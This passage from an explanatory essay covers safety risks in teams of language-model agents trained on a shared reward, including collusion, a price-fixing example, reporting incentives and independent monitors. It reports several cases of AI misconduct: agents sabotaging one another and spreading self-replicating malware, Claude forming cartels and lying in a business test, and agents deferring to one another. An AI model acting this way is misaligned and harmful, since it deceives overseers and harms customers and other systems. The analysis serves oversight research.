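Neither experiment tested a team that had trained on a shared reward. Zhang's survey, which goes up to May 2026, tabulates what studies of language-model teams have covered. Ten of the table's eleven groups of training methods have no entry for safety, including those containing *MALT*, *MAPoRL* and *Dr. MAS*. So there is much less evidence on whether training a team on a shared reward widens or narrows the ethics gap than on whether it improves performance.

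### What a shared reward can and can't prevent

The Cooperative AI Foundation's report on the subject gives some idea of what to expect. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide failures into three kinds according to what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate:

| Failure | What happens | What a shared reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together | leaves it in place |
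| Conflict | agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for some and worse for none | removes the incentive for it |
| Collusion | agents cooperate where people don't want them to | may make it easier |

Agents with a shared reward can still miscoordinate, just as two drivers who both want to avoid a crash can swerve into each other. But a shared reward does remove a major reason for conflict. Anderson describes an experiment by Anthropic in which Claude agents shared a codebase but had been told to translate it into different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some used self-replicating malware. If they had all earned the same reward for the same translation, they would have gained nothing by fighting. Some conflict could remain, though, because a shared reward doesn't guarantee that agents learn the same goal, as with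 the tester and the reviewer in the first section.

Collusion becomes easier because a shared reward removes the temptation to break ranks. Suppose two agents set prices for competing shops, with these weekly profits for shop 1 and shop 2:

| | Shop 2 keeps its price high | Shop 2 cuts its price |
|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 keeps its price high | 10, 10 | 2, 15 |
| Shop 1 cuts its price | 15, 2 | 6, 6 |

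If each agent earns only its own shop's profit, it makes more by cutting its price, whatever the other agent does, and customers benefit. If each agent earns the two shops' combined profit, that profit is 20 if both keep prices high, 17 if one cuts and 12 if both cut, so neither agent has any reason to cut its price.

Like the savers in the bank's campaign, the customers are outside the team, and the reward doesn't account for their interests. An agent that objected to the campaign would lower the whole team's reward, including its own.

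Agents can also collude without a shared reward. Hammond and colleagues cite Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations that began using pricing algorithms. In markets with two competitors, margins rose by 28%, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other.

Training on other tasks can have a similar effect. Anderson reports that Claude often formed illegal cartels and lied in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out for Opus 4.8.

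Anderson worries that cooperative training will make agents too ready to defer to one another. OpenAI believes that training its agents to work as subagents was an important cause of such deference during the Hugging Face incident.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest response to narrow roles is to give one member a view of the whole. The single agents in Shen and colleagues' study had such a view, and they usually behaved better. But the communications director saw each proposal in full, and this did not prevent the harmful ones, so the member with the full view probably also needs the power to stop the work. In ChatDev, the simulated software company, giving one agent the final say helped the team finish more tasks, but that does not show whether it would make a team more ethical.

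Designers could also reward agents for reporting problems to people. Suppose the bank's team earns 1 if the campaign goes ahead and 0 if people stop it. The checker gets *b* if people uphold its report, and pays a charge *c* if they reject the report and let the campaign continue. If *p* is the chance that they uphold it, reporting pays better than silence when

*p* · *b* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) > 1, or *p* > *c* / (*b* − 1 + *c*).

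With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the checker gains by reporting whenever it thinks the report is more likely than not to be upheld. Without the charge, it would gain by reporting every campaign. With *b* below 1, it never gains by reporting, because it loses more in team reward from an upheld report than it earns.

The checker, like a tester rewarded for finding faults, should not be able to cause the mistakes it reports. The scheme also relies on people judging reports correctly. Anderson warns that adding another model to penalise bad behaviour won't work as long as the behaviour still earns a high reward, because training can then favour subtler versions of it. Shen and colleagues changed only the prompts, so their results don't show how trained agents would respond to a reward for reporting.

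Some indirect evidence supports using independent reviewers. The models that scored the consulting proposals were in effect outside reviewers, since they saw the finished work, had explicit ethical criteria and gained nothing from pleasing the client. They gave many of the teams' proposals low marks, so models could detect the problems when asked to look for them. However, their scores correlated only moderately with people's scores (0.57).

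This doesn't show that a team would improve if such a reviewer could reject its work. Shen and colleagues list mitigation experiments among their contributions and state that simple reviews do not close the gap, but their paper reports no results from those experiments and leaves mitigation to future work.

Even independent reviewers may miss the same things if they are copies of one model. Suppose each checker misses 20% of faults. If the misses are independent, adding checkers quickly reduces the share that nobody notices. But suppose half of the missed faults are ones that no copy of the model can see:

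| Checkers | Missed by all, if misses are independent | Missed by all, if half are shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |

The designers can't get below 10% by adding more copies. Hammond and colleagues therefore recommend using varied models, and Anderson recommends monitoring a team with models from a different family than its members.

Variety can also make coordination harder. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5 on different driving conventions, one to move right for an emergency vehicle and the other to move left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while pairs without this training failed in 2. This difficulty matters less for an outside reviewer, which can judge finished work without coordinating with the team.

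It is less clear how much variety different developers' models provide. Hammond and colleagues point out that these models' training data overlap heavily. Keshmirian and colleagues tested models from four developers, and all of them became more willing to accept direct harm when they deliberated with copies of themselves. A group of models from different developers might still correct some of its members' errors, but these results give no reason to assume that it would avoid the same shift.
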